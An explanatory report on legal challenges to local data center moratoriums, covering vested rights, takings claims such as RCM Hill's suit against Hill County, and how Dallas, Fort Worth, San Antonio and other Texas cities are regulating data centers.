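Raeden's planned data center on the former McLouth Steel property in Gibraltar, Michigan, would draw 100 megawatts. The company applied for site plan approval in February 2026, and the city adopted a one-year moratorium on March 9, according to *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026). Raeden and the landowner, Cal Realty, sued in federal court on August 17.

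The plaintiffs allege that the zoning already allowed the project and that the city adopted the moratorium "specifically to suspend or defeat review" of their application. The city also states in a fact sheet that the zoning permits a data center, Planet Detroit reported. Raeden argues that the city should have reviewed and decided the application under its existing ordinances.

Gibraltar had not answered the complaint by late August. The city administrator declined to comment, and council members did not mention the suit at their next meeting. In March, the city had said it needed the year to prepare for data centers. The case was before Judge Robert White, and the August reports mention no ruling.

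Under Michigan's ordinary rule, Raeden has no vested right. It has not reported receiving a building permit, and it plans to reuse an existing building, so little may have changed on the site. An application does not create a vested right, even if it meets every requirement.

Raeden's best state-law argument is therefore that the city acted in bad faith. The short time between the application and the moratorium only weakly supports this. Brian Connolly, the University of Michigan researcher, told Planet Detroit that moratoriums adopted after a new land use appears tend to hold up in court, though governments can get into trouble by extending them indefinitely.

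The companies have a better argument about the review itself. Michigan's zoning statute requires officials to approve a site plan that meets the ordinance's standards and other applicable law. That gives the companies a basis for claiming a property interest in approval, which a federal due process claim requires. It also helps that Cal Realty is a plaintiff, because it owns the land, while Raeden has only a conditional contract to buy it. The city can still argue that the moratorium is now part of the applicable law.

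Connolly also suggested that the suit might be a placeholder that the companies could amend if Gibraltar adopted rules that blocked the project. A vested right would help them more in that case, because it could exempt them from the permanent rules as well as the pause.

### One project under three states' rules

Suppose a developer has a contract to buy 100 acres in an industrial district. In January, the zoning office sends a letter verifying that the district allows data centers by right. The developer spends $2 million on engineering and files a complete application for site plan approval on March 1. On March 15, before officials decide, the local government adopts a one-year moratorium with no exemptions.

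| What the developer has | Georgia | Michigan | Texas city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land contract | No vested right | No vested right | No vested right |
| Zoning letter and later spending | Possible vested right under *Barker* | Estoppel only in exceptional circumstances | Estoppel unlikely |
| Filed application | Vested right if it counts as a proper permit application | No vested right | Right to the rules in force on March 1 |
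| What it may finish | Probably the data center | Nothing yet | The data center, if it meets the old rules |

In Georgia, the developer would probably win based on its application and use the letter as a second argument. The government could reply that a site plan is not the kind of permit application that *WMM Properties* protects. It could also call the letter a neutral statement of the zoning, as in *Brown*, especially if the code listed data centers by name. The developer does not yet own the land, so it would be wise to have the seller join the suit.

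In Michigan, the developer must wait for the moratorium to end and then comply with whatever new rules follow. Its $2 million in engineering does not count as construction. A developer with permits and a building under way, as Prologis has in Ohio, would be in a much stronger position.

In Texas, the city must process the application under the March 1 rules and use the same rules for later permits, although most updates to building and fire codes still apply. The developer does not have to show what it spent or what the zoning office told it. This protection is less useful in a county that requires few permits. Hill County told RCM Hill in its letter that the company needed no building permit, so a developer there may have little to file.

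The order of events can change which state's law most favors a developer. If the moratorium had passed on February 15, before the application, the developer would have no right to the old rules in Texas but could still argue *Barker* in Georgia. Shadowbox has assurances but applied late, so it is better off in Georgia than it would be in Texas. Raeden applied in time but has no permit, so it would be better off in Texas than it is in Michigan.

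### The risk of locking in outdated codes

Local governments object that early vesting lets developers build under rules written without data centers in mind. In DeKalb County, for example, a January 2026 draft of the rules would have required a special land use permit for the two largest classes of data center, partly because of their scale (DeKalb County, 2026). If Shadowbox wins, it could build by right under a 2015 code that does not mention data centers. County commissioners would not vote on the project, whose planned power demand is more than six times Raeden's.

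Early vesting also rewards the rush to file that moratoriums are meant to prevent. In Texas, an application can preserve the old rules for a project for years. A local government may set an expiration date for a project that makes no progress, but no sooner than five years after the first application. Filing for another permit can count as progress, so a developer can keep the old rules without building much.

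Late vesting also has drawbacks. A town can let a developer spend millions on plans and studies, then change the rules just before issuing the permit. It also gives developers a reason to start construction before they have settled questions about noise or water. And governments are sometimes responsible for their outdated codes. A DeKalb County planner recommended an amendment in June 2023, two years before the moratorium, and commissioners rejected the one that staff eventually wrote.

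A state could protect developers who filed before anyone proposed new rules, and limit the damage by requiring detailed applications and letting unused rights expire after a year or two. Counties can reduce the risk from assurances more simply, by stating in zoning letters that the letter describes the current rules, does not approve any project and does not promise that the rules will stay the same. After *Brown*, a Georgia developer that spent money relying on such a letter would struggle to argue that it was an assurance.

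## Whether a moratorium is a taking, and what it would cost

The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies that requirement to states and local governments. While a developer with a vested right can finish its project, one that wins a takings claim gets money, and the government can usually keep its restriction if it pays.

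RCM Hill's suit against Hill County, Texas, best shows how a takings claim works because the company gave figures for its project. No court evaluated those figures because the county repealed its moratorium and settled. But the company would probably have lost its takings claim, and even if it had won, it would have received far less than the $100 million it demanded.

### When a regulation is a taking

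A government that seizes land for a road must pay for it. Regulations are harder to judge, because nearly every land-use rule lowers the value of some property. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), the Supreme Court held that a regulation is a taking if it goes "too far," and it has been defining that limit in later cases ever since.

A regulation that leaves land with no economic use is almost always a taking. In 1986, David Lucas paid $975,000 for two lots on a South Carolina barrier island, where he planned to build houses. Two years later, the state barred him from building any permanent home there. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless and awarded him $1,232,387.50. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government must compensate an owner for a total loss of economic use, even when it has good reasons for the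 regulation. The only exception is for uses that the state's property or nuisance law already prohibited.

For smaller losses, courts use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Congressional Research Service (2005) lists three main factors: the regulation's economic impact, how far it interferes with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government action. Courts must also consider the whole property, not only the part the rule affects. The terminal's owner could not use the space above the building but could still run the terminal, and it lost the case.

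Owners rarely win under *Penn Central*, so developers would rather rely on *Lucas*. But *Lucas* fits data center bans poorly, because an owner who cannot build a data center can usually still farm the land or build a warehouse.

### Why a pause is usually not a taking

A government may still owe compensation for a taking after it repeals the rule that caused it. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), a church challenged a ban on rebuilding its flooded campground. The Supreme Court held that if a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the taking lasted. The Court did not decide whether this ban was a taking, and the California courts later found that it was not.

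The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a moratorium is not automatically a taking that entitles landowners to payment. The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a regional plan. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their lots during that time. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, reasoned that an owner's interest extends over time, so a court must consider the whole interest and not just the 32 months, and that the land would regain its value when the moratorium ended.

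Stevens also worried that if every pause required payment, officials would rush their plans or stop using moratoriums, and owners would hurry to build before new rules arrived. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied in dissent that a government must pay when it takes over a lease, and that a temporary ban on all use has much the same effect on an owner. He noted that the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years, while the Lake Tahoe owners, by his count, had been unable to build for almost six.

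A moratorium can still be a taking under *Penn Central*, and Justice Stevens wrote that one lasting more than a year may deserve "special skepticism." Most data center moratoriums last a year or less. DeKalb County, Georgia, has extended its pause to almost 21 months, and Harvey County, Kansas, plans one of nearly three years, longer than the Lake Tahoe moratorium. Both counties would need to justify the length of their moratoriums.

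The Lake Tahoe owners were also under less time pressure than data center developers are. The trial court heard that people there waited an average of 25 years to build after buying a lot. A developer can lose a land contract or a grid connection within months, so it has a stronger argument that a moratorium interfered with its expectations.

Owners can take these claims straight to federal court because the Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Knick* that an owner has a right to compensation as soon as the government takes the property (Winston & Strawn, *Supreme Court Removes Obstacle to Takings Claims*, 2019).

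A takings claim must still be ripe, so an owner must generally ask for any available waiver first. RCM Hill did not ask for one, partly because it considered the waiver standards too vague, but a judge might have told it to apply.

### RCM Hill's claim of a total loss

RCM Hill signed contracts with four landowners between April 2025 and January 2026, according to *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*. The contracts gave it the right to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million, or roughly $100,000 an acre. The county appraisal district valued most of the land at $7,100 an acre. The company argued that only a data center could justify the price, so the moratorium had left the site with no economically viable use. It valued its contracts at "less than zero" because they now gave it the right to pay roughly $100,000 an acre for land valued at $7,100 an acre.

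The company had good reason to claim a total loss, because under *Lucas* it would not have had to prove that its expectations were reasonable, and the county could not have relied on the public benefits of the pause. RCM Hill argued *Penn Central* only as an alternative.

The plaintiff's own figures weaken its *Lucas* claim. At $7,100 an acre, 800 acres are worth about $5.7 million, so even a permanent ban would have reduced the site's value by about 93%. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court said that a 95% loss would not be total. An owner can still plant, graze or sell farmland even if a developer has agreed to pay more than it is worth. Hill County also had no zoning, so an owner could have built houses or most kinds of factory during the pause. And if the purchase price determined whether a loss was total, any developer could turn a partial loss into a total one by agreeing to pay enough.

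### Whether a purchase contract is property

RCM Hill did not own the land, so it claimed property rights in its contracts. It cited *RRI Realty Corp. v. Village of Southampton* (1989), in which a federal appeals court said that an option to buy land could count as property under the Due Process Clause. A judge would probably accept that a purchase contract is some kind of property, but RCM Hill would have a harder time showing that the county took it.

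In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost the benefit of a contract to buy steel below the market price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court agreed that the contract was property but held that the government had frustrated it without taking it. Hill County had a stronger defense because it had not seized the land. The owners could still sell to RCM Hill at the agreed price, which also weakens the company's separate claim that the moratorium violated the Texas Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts.

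A contract does give a developer one argument that a landowner lacks. Stevens reasoned that land regains its value when a pause ends, but a contract that expires during the pause does not. If RCM Hill's contracts would have expired before May 2027, the moratorium could have destroyed the company's entire interest. But RCM Hill gave no expiry dates in its complaint, and the moratorium's repeal after 23 days made this argument hard to make.

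The four landowners might also have had claims, since they stood to lose the sales. K&L Gates advises companies to state in their contracts which party owns and controls any claim for government compensation. Without such a clause, a buyer and a seller could both claim the same loss.

### How a court might weigh the *Penn Central* factors

Texas courts have largely followed the federal tests, and the closest Texas precedent favors the county. In that case, Sheffield Development contracted in 1996 to buy about 194 acres in Glenn Heights, near Dallas, for $600 an acre. City officials were discussing a moratorium and stricter zoning but did not tell the company because they feared it would file its plans first. The city then halted development for a total of 15 months and rezoned the land for fewer houses. The mayor testified that one council member had wanted more leverage over the developer.

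In *Sheffield Development Company, Inc. v. City of Glenn Heights, Texas* (2004), Justice Hecht rejected claims that a rezoning and the later part of a 15-month moratorium were takings. A jury had found that the rezoning halved the land's value, from $970,000 to $485,000, and an appeals court had held that the later part of the moratorium, like the rezoning, was a taking. If a 15-month pause that officials prolonged partly for leverage was not a taking, a 12-month pause for study is unlikely to be one.

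RCM Hill could claim a larger economic loss than Sheffield, whose land was still worth about four times its purchase price. But the 93% figure is for a permanent ban. A court would have to adjust it for a pause of at most a year, after which RCM Hill might have been able to build.

The company could reasonably expect more freedom than a developer in a city, because Texas counties have little power over land use. But the county judge, in a letter to the company, described the current rules without promising that they would last. The company had also invested little relative to the size of the project. It had spent nearly $1 million, while the land alone would cost over $80 million.

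On the character of the government's action, RCM Hill argued that the county had knowingly adopted an illegal moratorium and placed the whole burden on a few kinds of project. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Lingle v. Chevron U.S.A. Inc.* (2005), however, a takings claim normally assumes that the government acted validly, and the question is whether it must pay. If the action was invalid, the usual remedy is to strike it down. RCM Hill's argument that the county lacked the power to adopt a moratorium therefore helped its case for striking down the moratorium more than its claim for compensation.

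The county could not have won just by showing that it acted for public safety. In *The Commons of Lake Houston, Ltd. v. City of Houston, Texas*, a developer challenged Houston's decision after Hurricane Harvey to make builders raise structures higher in floodplains. The Texas Supreme Court held in March 2025 that a valid use of the police power can still be a taking, according to inversecondemnation's *breaking texas takings law enters the 20th century* (2025), a post by a lawyer whose firm had filed a brief in the case.

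Texas developers have had more success arguing that a moratorium does not apply to them than that it is a taking. In *City of Lorena v. BMTP Holdings, LP* (Texas Supreme Court, 2014), the city had approved a subdivision and then enforced a moratorium against it because of limited sewer capacity. The landowner claimed a taking and also argued that the earlier approval protected it from the moratorium. The court accepted the second argument. Sheffield likewise kept the chance to prove that the old rules applied to it because it had filed its plans during a gap in the moratorium. RCM Hill had no county approval or filing to rely on.

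K&L Gates expected the takings claims to attract the most national attention, but thought the developers' strongest argument in Texas was perhaps that a county lacks the power to impose a moratorium. The precedents support ranking that argument above the takings claims.

### The grid deadlines

RCM Hill's most urgent concern was its place in Batch Zero, ERCOT's one-time study of large projects. The company had to make its attestation by July 10 and post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, which came to $61.75 million for its 1,235-megawatt project. ERCOT was to classify each project by August 7. The company said that investors and lenders lost interest in funding the deposit after the county's vote, and that talks with possible tenants stopped.

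These are serious commercial harms, but a place in the study was probably not property. RCM Hill sued in May, when the rules were still a draft. State regulators approved them on June 18, and they took effect on July 11, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). A company can hardly claim an entitlement under rules that regulators can still change. It would also have been ERCOT, not the county, that removed the project.

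The county repealed its moratorium in time for RCM Hill to meet the July deadlines, but the state then delayed the study. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered audits of all data centers before they could connect to the grid. In response, ERCOT said it would miss its August 7 date, according to *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026). *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the order could cost projects up to $15 billion.

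If RCM Hill's suit had continued, the county could have blamed the state for much of any later delay. The company would have had to distinguish the harm caused by the county's 23-day moratorium from the harm caused by a state pause that also affected its competitors.

### What the loss was worth

RCM Hill claimed more than $100 million in damages and, elsewhere in its complaint, warned of losses in the hundreds of millions. It did not show how it calculated either figure, and every other amount it gave is smaller.

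| Possible measure | Calculation | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | Studies, deposits and other costs | Nearly $1 million | Some of the work may still be useful |
| Grid deposit | 1,235 MW × $50,000 | $61.75 million | Unpaid when the company sued, and partly refundable |
| Fall in land value | 800 acres × ($100,000 − $7,100) | About $74.3 million | Assumes a permanent ban and a buyer that must complete the purchase |
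| Purchase price | 800 acres × $100,000 | About $80 million | Mostly unpaid, and the company would receive the land |

Adding the deposit to the purchase price gives about $142 million, but that total counts money the company had not yet spent as a loss. FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit* reported that RCM Hill claimed to have spent nearly $1 million to buy the land. But that money had paid only for the right to buy it, along with studies and other preparations. The spending included $183,000 toward a grid study and a $100,000 deposit to an electric cooperative.

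Just compensation normally equals the market value of what the owner lost, which can exceed what the owner spent. RCM Hill could have argued that a large site with a good chance of grid power was worth much more than its contract price. To prove a $100 million loss this way, it would have needed to show that the site was worth about $180 million before the moratorium, because it still owed $80 million for the land. That is about $225,000 an acre, or $146,000 per megawatt. The company cited no appraisal or offer near that price.

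The repeal would have reduced any award further, because the rule from *First English* limits payment to "the period during which the taking was effective," and Hill County's moratorium lasted 23 days. RCM Hill left out those closing words when it quoted the rule, but acknowledged the limit in a footnote.

Courts often value a temporary taking by what it would cost to rent the property. If a fair return is 10% a year on the $74.3 million fall in land value, the county would owe about $470,000 for 23 days, or $7.4 million if the moratorium had run for a full year. Even these amounts are generous to RCM Hill, because they would compensate it as the owner of land it had not bought.

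Takings awards usually exclude lost business profits. A developer can seek those profits as damages for a due process violation, but it must prove them with reasonable certainty. ExoticRidge might seek them using its estimate of $120,000 a month. RCM Hill would have struggled to prove lost profits, since it was still looking for tenants and financing. Shadowbox's $30 million claim against DeKalb County is easier to assess because the company owns its site and has a record of its spending.

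### Who pays

A county pays a judgment from public money. Hill County had about 36,000 residents at the 2020 census, so a $100 million award would have cost about $2,800 per person.

Insurance may cover little of the cost. Local governments often have liability policies that pay to defend civil rights suits, but many policies exclude takings claims. Hill County paid its settlement from a contingency fund.

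RCM Hill also brought its due process claim against the three officials personally. It conceded that legislative immunity, which protects officials from personal liability for their votes, might apply, but argued that the immunity did not cover enforcing the moratorium. A commissioner reading a complaint like this may worry about being personally liable, as well as about the county's budget, even if the personal claim is unlikely to succeed.

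A local government that loses a Section 1983 suit also risks having to pay the plaintiff's attorney's fees, which are usually recoverable under 42 U.S.C. § 1988. The fees depend mainly on the hours the lawyers worked, so they can exceed a small award. But a plaintiff who wins only nominal damages may get no fees. In *Farrar v. Hobby* (1992), the plaintiffs sued for $17 million and won one dollar, and the Supreme Court held that they should receive no fees. RCM Hill had asked for nominal damages in case it could not prove a loss, so it risked the same result.

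A government can often avoid a fee award by repealing its rule early. The Supreme Court held in *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia* (2001) that a plaintiff has not prevailed if the defendant changes its conduct without a court order. Hill County's repeal therefore gave RCM Hill no right to fees under Section 1988. To have any chance of recovering fees, the company had to keep pursuing its claim for money, which may help explain why it did not drop the suit in June.

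Foreign investors may also be able to seek compensation under an investment treaty. K&L Gates suggests that they check whether a treaty covers them, because it may offer more protection than U.S. law does. Such a claim would normally be against the federal government, so a county would not pay the award.

A large demand can put pressure on a small government even when the claim is weak. If Hill County's commissioners thought RCM Hill had a 1% chance of winning $100 million, the county's expected cost was $1 million, excluding its own legal fees. If they thought a win would bring the company only $470,000, the expected cost was $4,700. An independent estimate of the damages could have helped the commissioners judge how much the county might lose, though it would not have made the moratorium legal.

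## How Dallas and other Texas cities are regulating data centers

Texas cities, unlike most Texas counties, can zone land, so they can control data centers by changing their zoning codes without first halting construction. Five Dallas council members proposed such a change on August 11, 2026. The same day, the Fort Worth City Council began the process for a 90-day moratorium. Because the legislature tightened the rules on city moratoriums in 2025, a Texas city can often adopt a permanent permit requirement, or even a ban, with fewer votes than it needs for a short moratorium.

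### The gap in Dallas's code

The Dallas proposal came from council members Laura Cadena, Zarin Gracey, Paul Ridley, Chad West and Gay Donnell Willis. In a memo, they asked the city to consider changing Chapters 51 and 51A of the Dallas Development Code, according to KERA News' *Dallas could be next Texas city to regulate data center land use*. Chapter 51A is the city's main zoning code, and Chapter 51 is an older version that still governs some districts.

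Neither chapter has a category for data centers. Staff classify them as a "communications exchange facility," a use that the code allows by right in many nonresidential and mixed-use districts, some of which also allow apartments. The five members wrote that data centers were spreading with "very little tailored oversight." West wanted them regulated "rather than allowed by right," according to *City Hall Roundup*.

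The memo said the city could either amend the rules for communications exchange facilities or create a new "data center" use with its own rules. The advantage of a new use is that stricter rules for data centers would not also apply to ordinary telephone and internet exchanges, which fall under the existing category. The memo did not commit the city to requiring a specific use permit (SUP), but West's comments suggest that he wants one or something similar.

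Dallas has had less controversy over data centers than its neighbors, but developers are planning large projects there. The data center company Equinix is developing an $836 million facility on Mockingbird Lane. The real estate company Crow Holdings reportedly plans a 245-megawatt campus on about 40 acres along the Stemmons corridor, starting with a 70-megawatt building on vacant land. That is about six megawatts an acre, roughly four times the density RCM Hill planned in rural Hill County. A city site leaves less room to separate noisy equipment from neighboring properties.

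### From a memo to an ordinance

The memo started a long process. It asked for a hearing within 30 days, but only on whether to authorize a later hearing about the code itself. The full sequence is:

1. The council holds the first hearing and votes on whether to authorize the amendment process.
2. Staff research other cities' rules and draft an amendment.
3. The Zoning Ordinance Advisory Committee, which the City Plan Commission appoints, reviews the draft.
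4. The City Plan Commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation.
5. The council holds its own hearing and votes on an ordinance.

Even minor changes go through the advisory committee, which reviews and discusses all information about a proposed amendment, according to the City of Dallas' *Code Amendments*. In 2026, the committee considered a change to the rules for home businesses that was needed only to match a new state law.

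The 30 days ended on September 10. Press coverage from then until early December does not appear to mention a vote on the proposal by the council or the plan commission, so data centers are probably still allowed by right. The five council members who signed would need at least three more votes on the 15-member council to pass an ordinance.

### What a permit would change for one site

Dallas already requires specific use permits (SUPs) for uses that may bother neighbors. According to a City of Dallas memo (2026), uses such as municipal waste incinerators and temporary concrete plants need an SUP, while churches and colleges do not. Hospitals need only a residential adjacency review, in which staff examine the site plan of a building near homes.

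Suppose a developer owns 40 acres in an industrial district where the code allows communications exchange facilities by right. The developer wants to build a 70-megawatt data center there and expand later.

| | Under the current code | If data centers needed an SUP |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | City staff | The council, after a plan commission recommendation |
| Public hearings | None | One before the commission and one before the council |
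| Test | Whether the plans meet the written standards | Whether the use also suits its surroundings and would not harm public health, safety or welfare |
| Conditions | Those in the code | The council can add limits for this site, such as on generator testing |
| Duration | Permanent | The council can set an expiration date |
| If the plans meet every standard | Staff must approve them | The council can still refuse |

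Dallas often grants specific use permits for a set number of years, sometimes with automatic renewal. The expiration date may worry developers as much as the risk of refusal, because a lender is unlikely to finance a data center that might lose its permit in five years. A developer would probably ask for a permanent permit or a very long one.

If the developer filed a permit application before the ordinance took effect, it could argue that Texas's vesting law entitled it to the old rules. Some zoning changes are exempt from that law and apply even to projects already underway, but changes that affect "property classification" are not exempt. The city might argue that an SUP requirement is exempt. The developer would also want its first application to describe the whole campus, because the city could otherwise treat a later expansion as a new project that needs an SUP.

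Under section 211.019 of the Local Government Code, a city that forces a lawful existing use to stop must either compensate the owner or let the use continue long enough for the owner to recover its losses. Dallas can avoid this obligation by letting existing data centers continue and requiring permits only for new ones and large expansions.

### State limits on city moratoriums

Dallas could also consider a moratorium, but state law would make it difficult. Subchapter E of chapter 212 of the Local Government Code requires a city to justify a moratorium with written findings, and the findings required depend on the city's reason. A city that cites a shortage of water, sewer, drainage or street capacity, a list that does not include electricity, must identify the facilities near their limits and confine the moratorium to the areas affected. A city that cites a need for other public facilities,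 such as fire stations, must show that the alternatives are unsatisfactory and that it has approved a work plan.

Cities that want time to write data center rules are more likely to use the provision for commercial property, which requires evidence that existing rules cannot prevent harm to public health, safety or welfare. The city must identify the harm, the area and types of property covered, and the goals of the new rules. Saying the zoning code is outdated would probably not be enough unless the city also explained what harm the code would allow.

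The procedure is strict as well. On the fastest schedule that the Texas Legislature allows, adoption takes 88 days:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The city publishes notice of the hearings and mails it to anyone who has formally asked for it |
| 30 | First public hearing |
| 60 | Second public hearing and first reading of the ordinance |
| 88 | Second reading and final vote |

At least three-fourths of all council members must vote yes on the final reading. That means 12 of 15 in Dallas, 9 of 11 in Fort Worth and San Antonio, and 6 of 7 in Denton. An absence has the same effect as a no vote.

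A moratorium lasts 90 days. The council can extend it to a total of no more than 180 days. To do so, it must hold another hearing and adopt findings that describe its progress and show that it will solve the problem in the added time. After the moratorium ends, the city must wait two years before adopting another that addresses the same harm, type of property or area. Landowners can seek a waiver by claiming a right under a development agreement or by paying for the public facilities that are in short supply. The council must vote on the waiver within 10 days of the request.

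Until September 2025, a Texas city could impose a moratorium much faster. It could stop accepting permit applications on the fifth business day after it published notice of a hearing, and its two readings could be four days apart. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the imposition by a municipality of a moratorium* ended that temporary freeze and added the second hearing, the 28-day gap and the three-fourths vote. The House passed it 127–17 and the Senate 26–5.

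The loss of the freeze matters most because developers now get about three months' warning, which they can use to file under the old code. A moratorium cannot affect vested projects or delay zoning applications filed before it took effect. The change protects developers from surprise, but a moratorium now has little effect on those ready to file.

The statute may not cover every data center moratorium. It applies only to moratoriums that affect residential or commercial property, and its definition of commercial property excludes land for heavy industrial use. A home-rule city could argue that it may pause data centers on such land without following the statute's limits, but it would risk a lawsuit. A developer would answer that the legislature did not mean to allow longer pauses for some buildings just because of their zoning.

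### Fort Worth's planned 90-day pause

Fort Worth is following the statute even though it reviews data centers under its standards for industrial districts. Its staff proposed new rules on June 2, but the zoning commission voted 7–4 against them on July 8 (Lopez, 2026, *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules*). According to the City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers*, commissioners wanted stronger regulation but could not agree on the amendments.

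The council voted unanimously on August 11 to begin the moratorium process. Lopez (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium takes first steps* that the moratorium would begin in February. The council held the first hearing on November 10 and plans to combine the second hearing with the first reading on January 12, 2027. It expects to take the final vote on February 23. If at least nine members vote yes, the moratorium will run until May 24, or until August 22 if the council extends it.

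Under this schedule, developers have 196 days from the August vote to file applications, more than twice the legal minimum. Fort Worth has one data center under construction, four proposed within the city and two proposed just outside it. The developers of these projects have ample time to protect them by filing if their plans are ready.

The council has also continued to approve projects. Two weeks after starting the moratorium process, it approved a $10 billion site plan for the developer Black Mountain, on the condition that the data center be 300 feet from homes, up from 150 (Lopez, 2026, *Fort Worth OKs $10B data center site plan with more green space*). The approval is consistent with the planned pause, which could not have stopped a project already in progress, but it shows that the council can win concessions without a moratorium.

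### What Fort Worth's commission recommended

On August 11 the council also created a Data Center and Infrastructure Commission to advise it. The commission's 11 voting members included community organizers, engineers and an executive from QTS, a data center company. After six meetings, it presented 19 recommendations on November 10. Eight continue current city practice, five build on the staff's June proposals and six are new.

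The commission's land-use recommendations would change the most in Fort Worth. The city requires side and rear setbacks of 50 feet between industrial buildings and houses, and exempts industrial districts from its noise limits. The commission recommended at least 350 feet between data centers and homes or other sensitive places, with more for taller buildings. It also recommended that the city assess, verify and enforce noise standards for data centers. Those standards would probably protect residents more than the distance would, because moving equipment from 300 to 350 feet away reduces its sound by only about one decibel.

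The commission recommended closed-loop cooling to reduce water use. The city estimates that a closed-loop data center on 100 acres uses 300,000 to 1 million gallons a month, compared with 4 million to 6 million for one with evaporative cooling and about 2 million for houses on the same amount of land. The council had already adopted a closed-loop requirement on August 11 through its water utility's policies, without needing a moratorium.

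The other recommendations deal mainly with information and tax incentives. For example, companies seeking incentives would have to give the city a technical fact sheet and make verifiable commitments about the grid. Fort Worth cannot control grid connections, but it can set conditions on incentives because it is not required to offer them.

Fort Worth's summary of the recommendations does not mention case-by-case council approval, so the city may keep allowing data centers by right under stricter standards. Dallas, by contrast, is considering giving its council a vote on each one. Fort Worth has a financial reason not to exclude data centers, which have produced more than $83 million in city property taxes over the past five years.

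The commission's work could make the moratorium harder to defend. The council must find that existing rules are inadequate, but by February it will have had detailed proposals for more than three months. A developer could argue that the city doesn't need a pause because it could adopt the proposed rules. The council can answer that it needs time to draft an ordinance and hold hearings, which is a reasonable argument for a 90-day pause but a weaker one for 180 days.

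### Denton's narrow majority

The city council of Denton, north of Fort Worth, voted 4–3 in early August to proceed with a possible moratorium (McPhate, 2026, *Denton moves toward data center moratorium; City Council weighs stricter development rules*). The council had approved the city's second data center in January, and residents had made data centers an issue in the local campaign. Denton held its first hearing on the moratorium on September 22, while the data center company Core Scientific was looking at more land there (McPhate, 2026, *Denton holds first hearing on a data center moratorium*).

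The council voted 4–3 to start the process, but the final reading needs six votes, so at least two of the three opponents would have to change their minds. The earliest date for that reading was November 19. Meanwhile, the hearings may have encouraged developers to file sooner, a risk for any council that starts the process without the votes to complete it.

### Permits in San Antonio, Lewisville and Mesquite

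San Antonio considered a moratorium but chose permits instead. Council member Ric Galvan asked for a policy discussion in October 2025, according to the City of San Antonio's *Data Centers UDC Amendments*. By late April 2026, a council committee had advanced proposals to require specific use zoning for every new data center, according to the city's *District 6 Calls for Feedback on Proposed Data Center Regulations* (2026).

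On August 7, Galvan and two colleagues called for a pause on new data centers while San Antonio finished its rules. The pause would have stopped officials from accepting plan and permit applications and from issuing site permits, according to the City of San Antonio's *D6 Councilmember Calls for Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026). The council member for District 9 objected that the city had a budget deficit and needed the tax revenue. She added that local data centers used just 0.1% of the water utility's drinking water, less than the utility lost through leaks, according to the City of San Antonio's *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium*.

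A proposed data center moratorium in San Antonio survived a divided council discussion, according to Deceleration's *Data center moratorium proposal squeaks forward in San Antonio*. The council did not adopt a moratorium then, and Mayor Gina Ortiz Jones joined Galvan in supporting case-by-case approval, according to the San Antonio Current. Sundeen's (2026) *San Antonio leaders will now have to OK every new data center* reported that the council voted on October 29 to require its permission for every new data center.

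That vote came 83 days after Galvan's memo. If the city had begun the moratorium process on the day of the memo, the moratorium could not have started until November 3, even on the fastest legal schedule. The City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* also estimates that the process takes about three months. San Antonio's staff had already spent months on the code, so a city starting from nothing would probably take longer than San Antonio did.

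Smaller cities in the Dallas area had already acted. Lewisville's council voted on June 15 to require a special use permit for any data center (Pearce, 2026, *Lewisville approves stricter regulations on data center applications*). On July 20, Mesquite adopted a similar requirement for a conditional use permit, 77 days after staff first presented the idea to the council.

Mesquite limits data centers to industrial areas and requires a permit for each one, which the council reviews for noise, traffic, water use and other effects. The City of Mesquite's *Ordinance No. 5259* (2026) exempts a hospital's or company's own data center from the permit if it sits inside the main building and takes up no more than a quarter of the floor area. Dallas would need a similar exemption, or an office with a large server room might need a council vote.

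Mesquite's ordinance also prepares the city for a lawsuit. It explains how data centers differ from other industrial buildings, states that the old code had no standards for them, and lists the state laws that give the city its zoning power. It states that the city is not trying to regulate electricity in ways that state law forbids. It also notes that Mesquite has no data centers, so the rules do not threaten an existing one. Hawkins County, Tennessee, by contrast, adopted its ban with little explanation and no study.

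Mesquite's rules for cryptocurrency mines are more open to legal challenge. The city banned commercial mines in every district because of their noise, pollution and use of resources. A miner could object that the city will consider permits for AI data centers, which can have the same effects, but not for mines. The miner would probably lose, because the city would need only a rational reason for the difference, such as the larger number of jobs it expects from other data centers.

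A city that requires an SUP can still allow data centers. In Plano, another Dallas suburb, the planning commission recommended approving a permit in February 2024 for a data center of more than 450,000 square feet, according to Community Impact's *Plano commission recommends approval of data center expansions* (2024).

### Bans in San Marcos and Austin

San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, went further on June 16 and prohibited data centers in every zoning district. It may be the first Texas city to do so, according to KSAT's *San Marcos City Council votes to prohibit data centers citywide* (2026). Lorenzo Gonzalez, who supported the ban, said he had first looked into data centers as a source of economic opportunity for a city where many families struggle financially.

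In late August, Austin began the process of banning large data centers (Bingamon, 2026, *Council Begins Process of Banning Large-Scale Data Centers*). A ban based on size is easier to defend than a total ban because the city can tie the limit to noise or water demand while still allowing the industry to operate.

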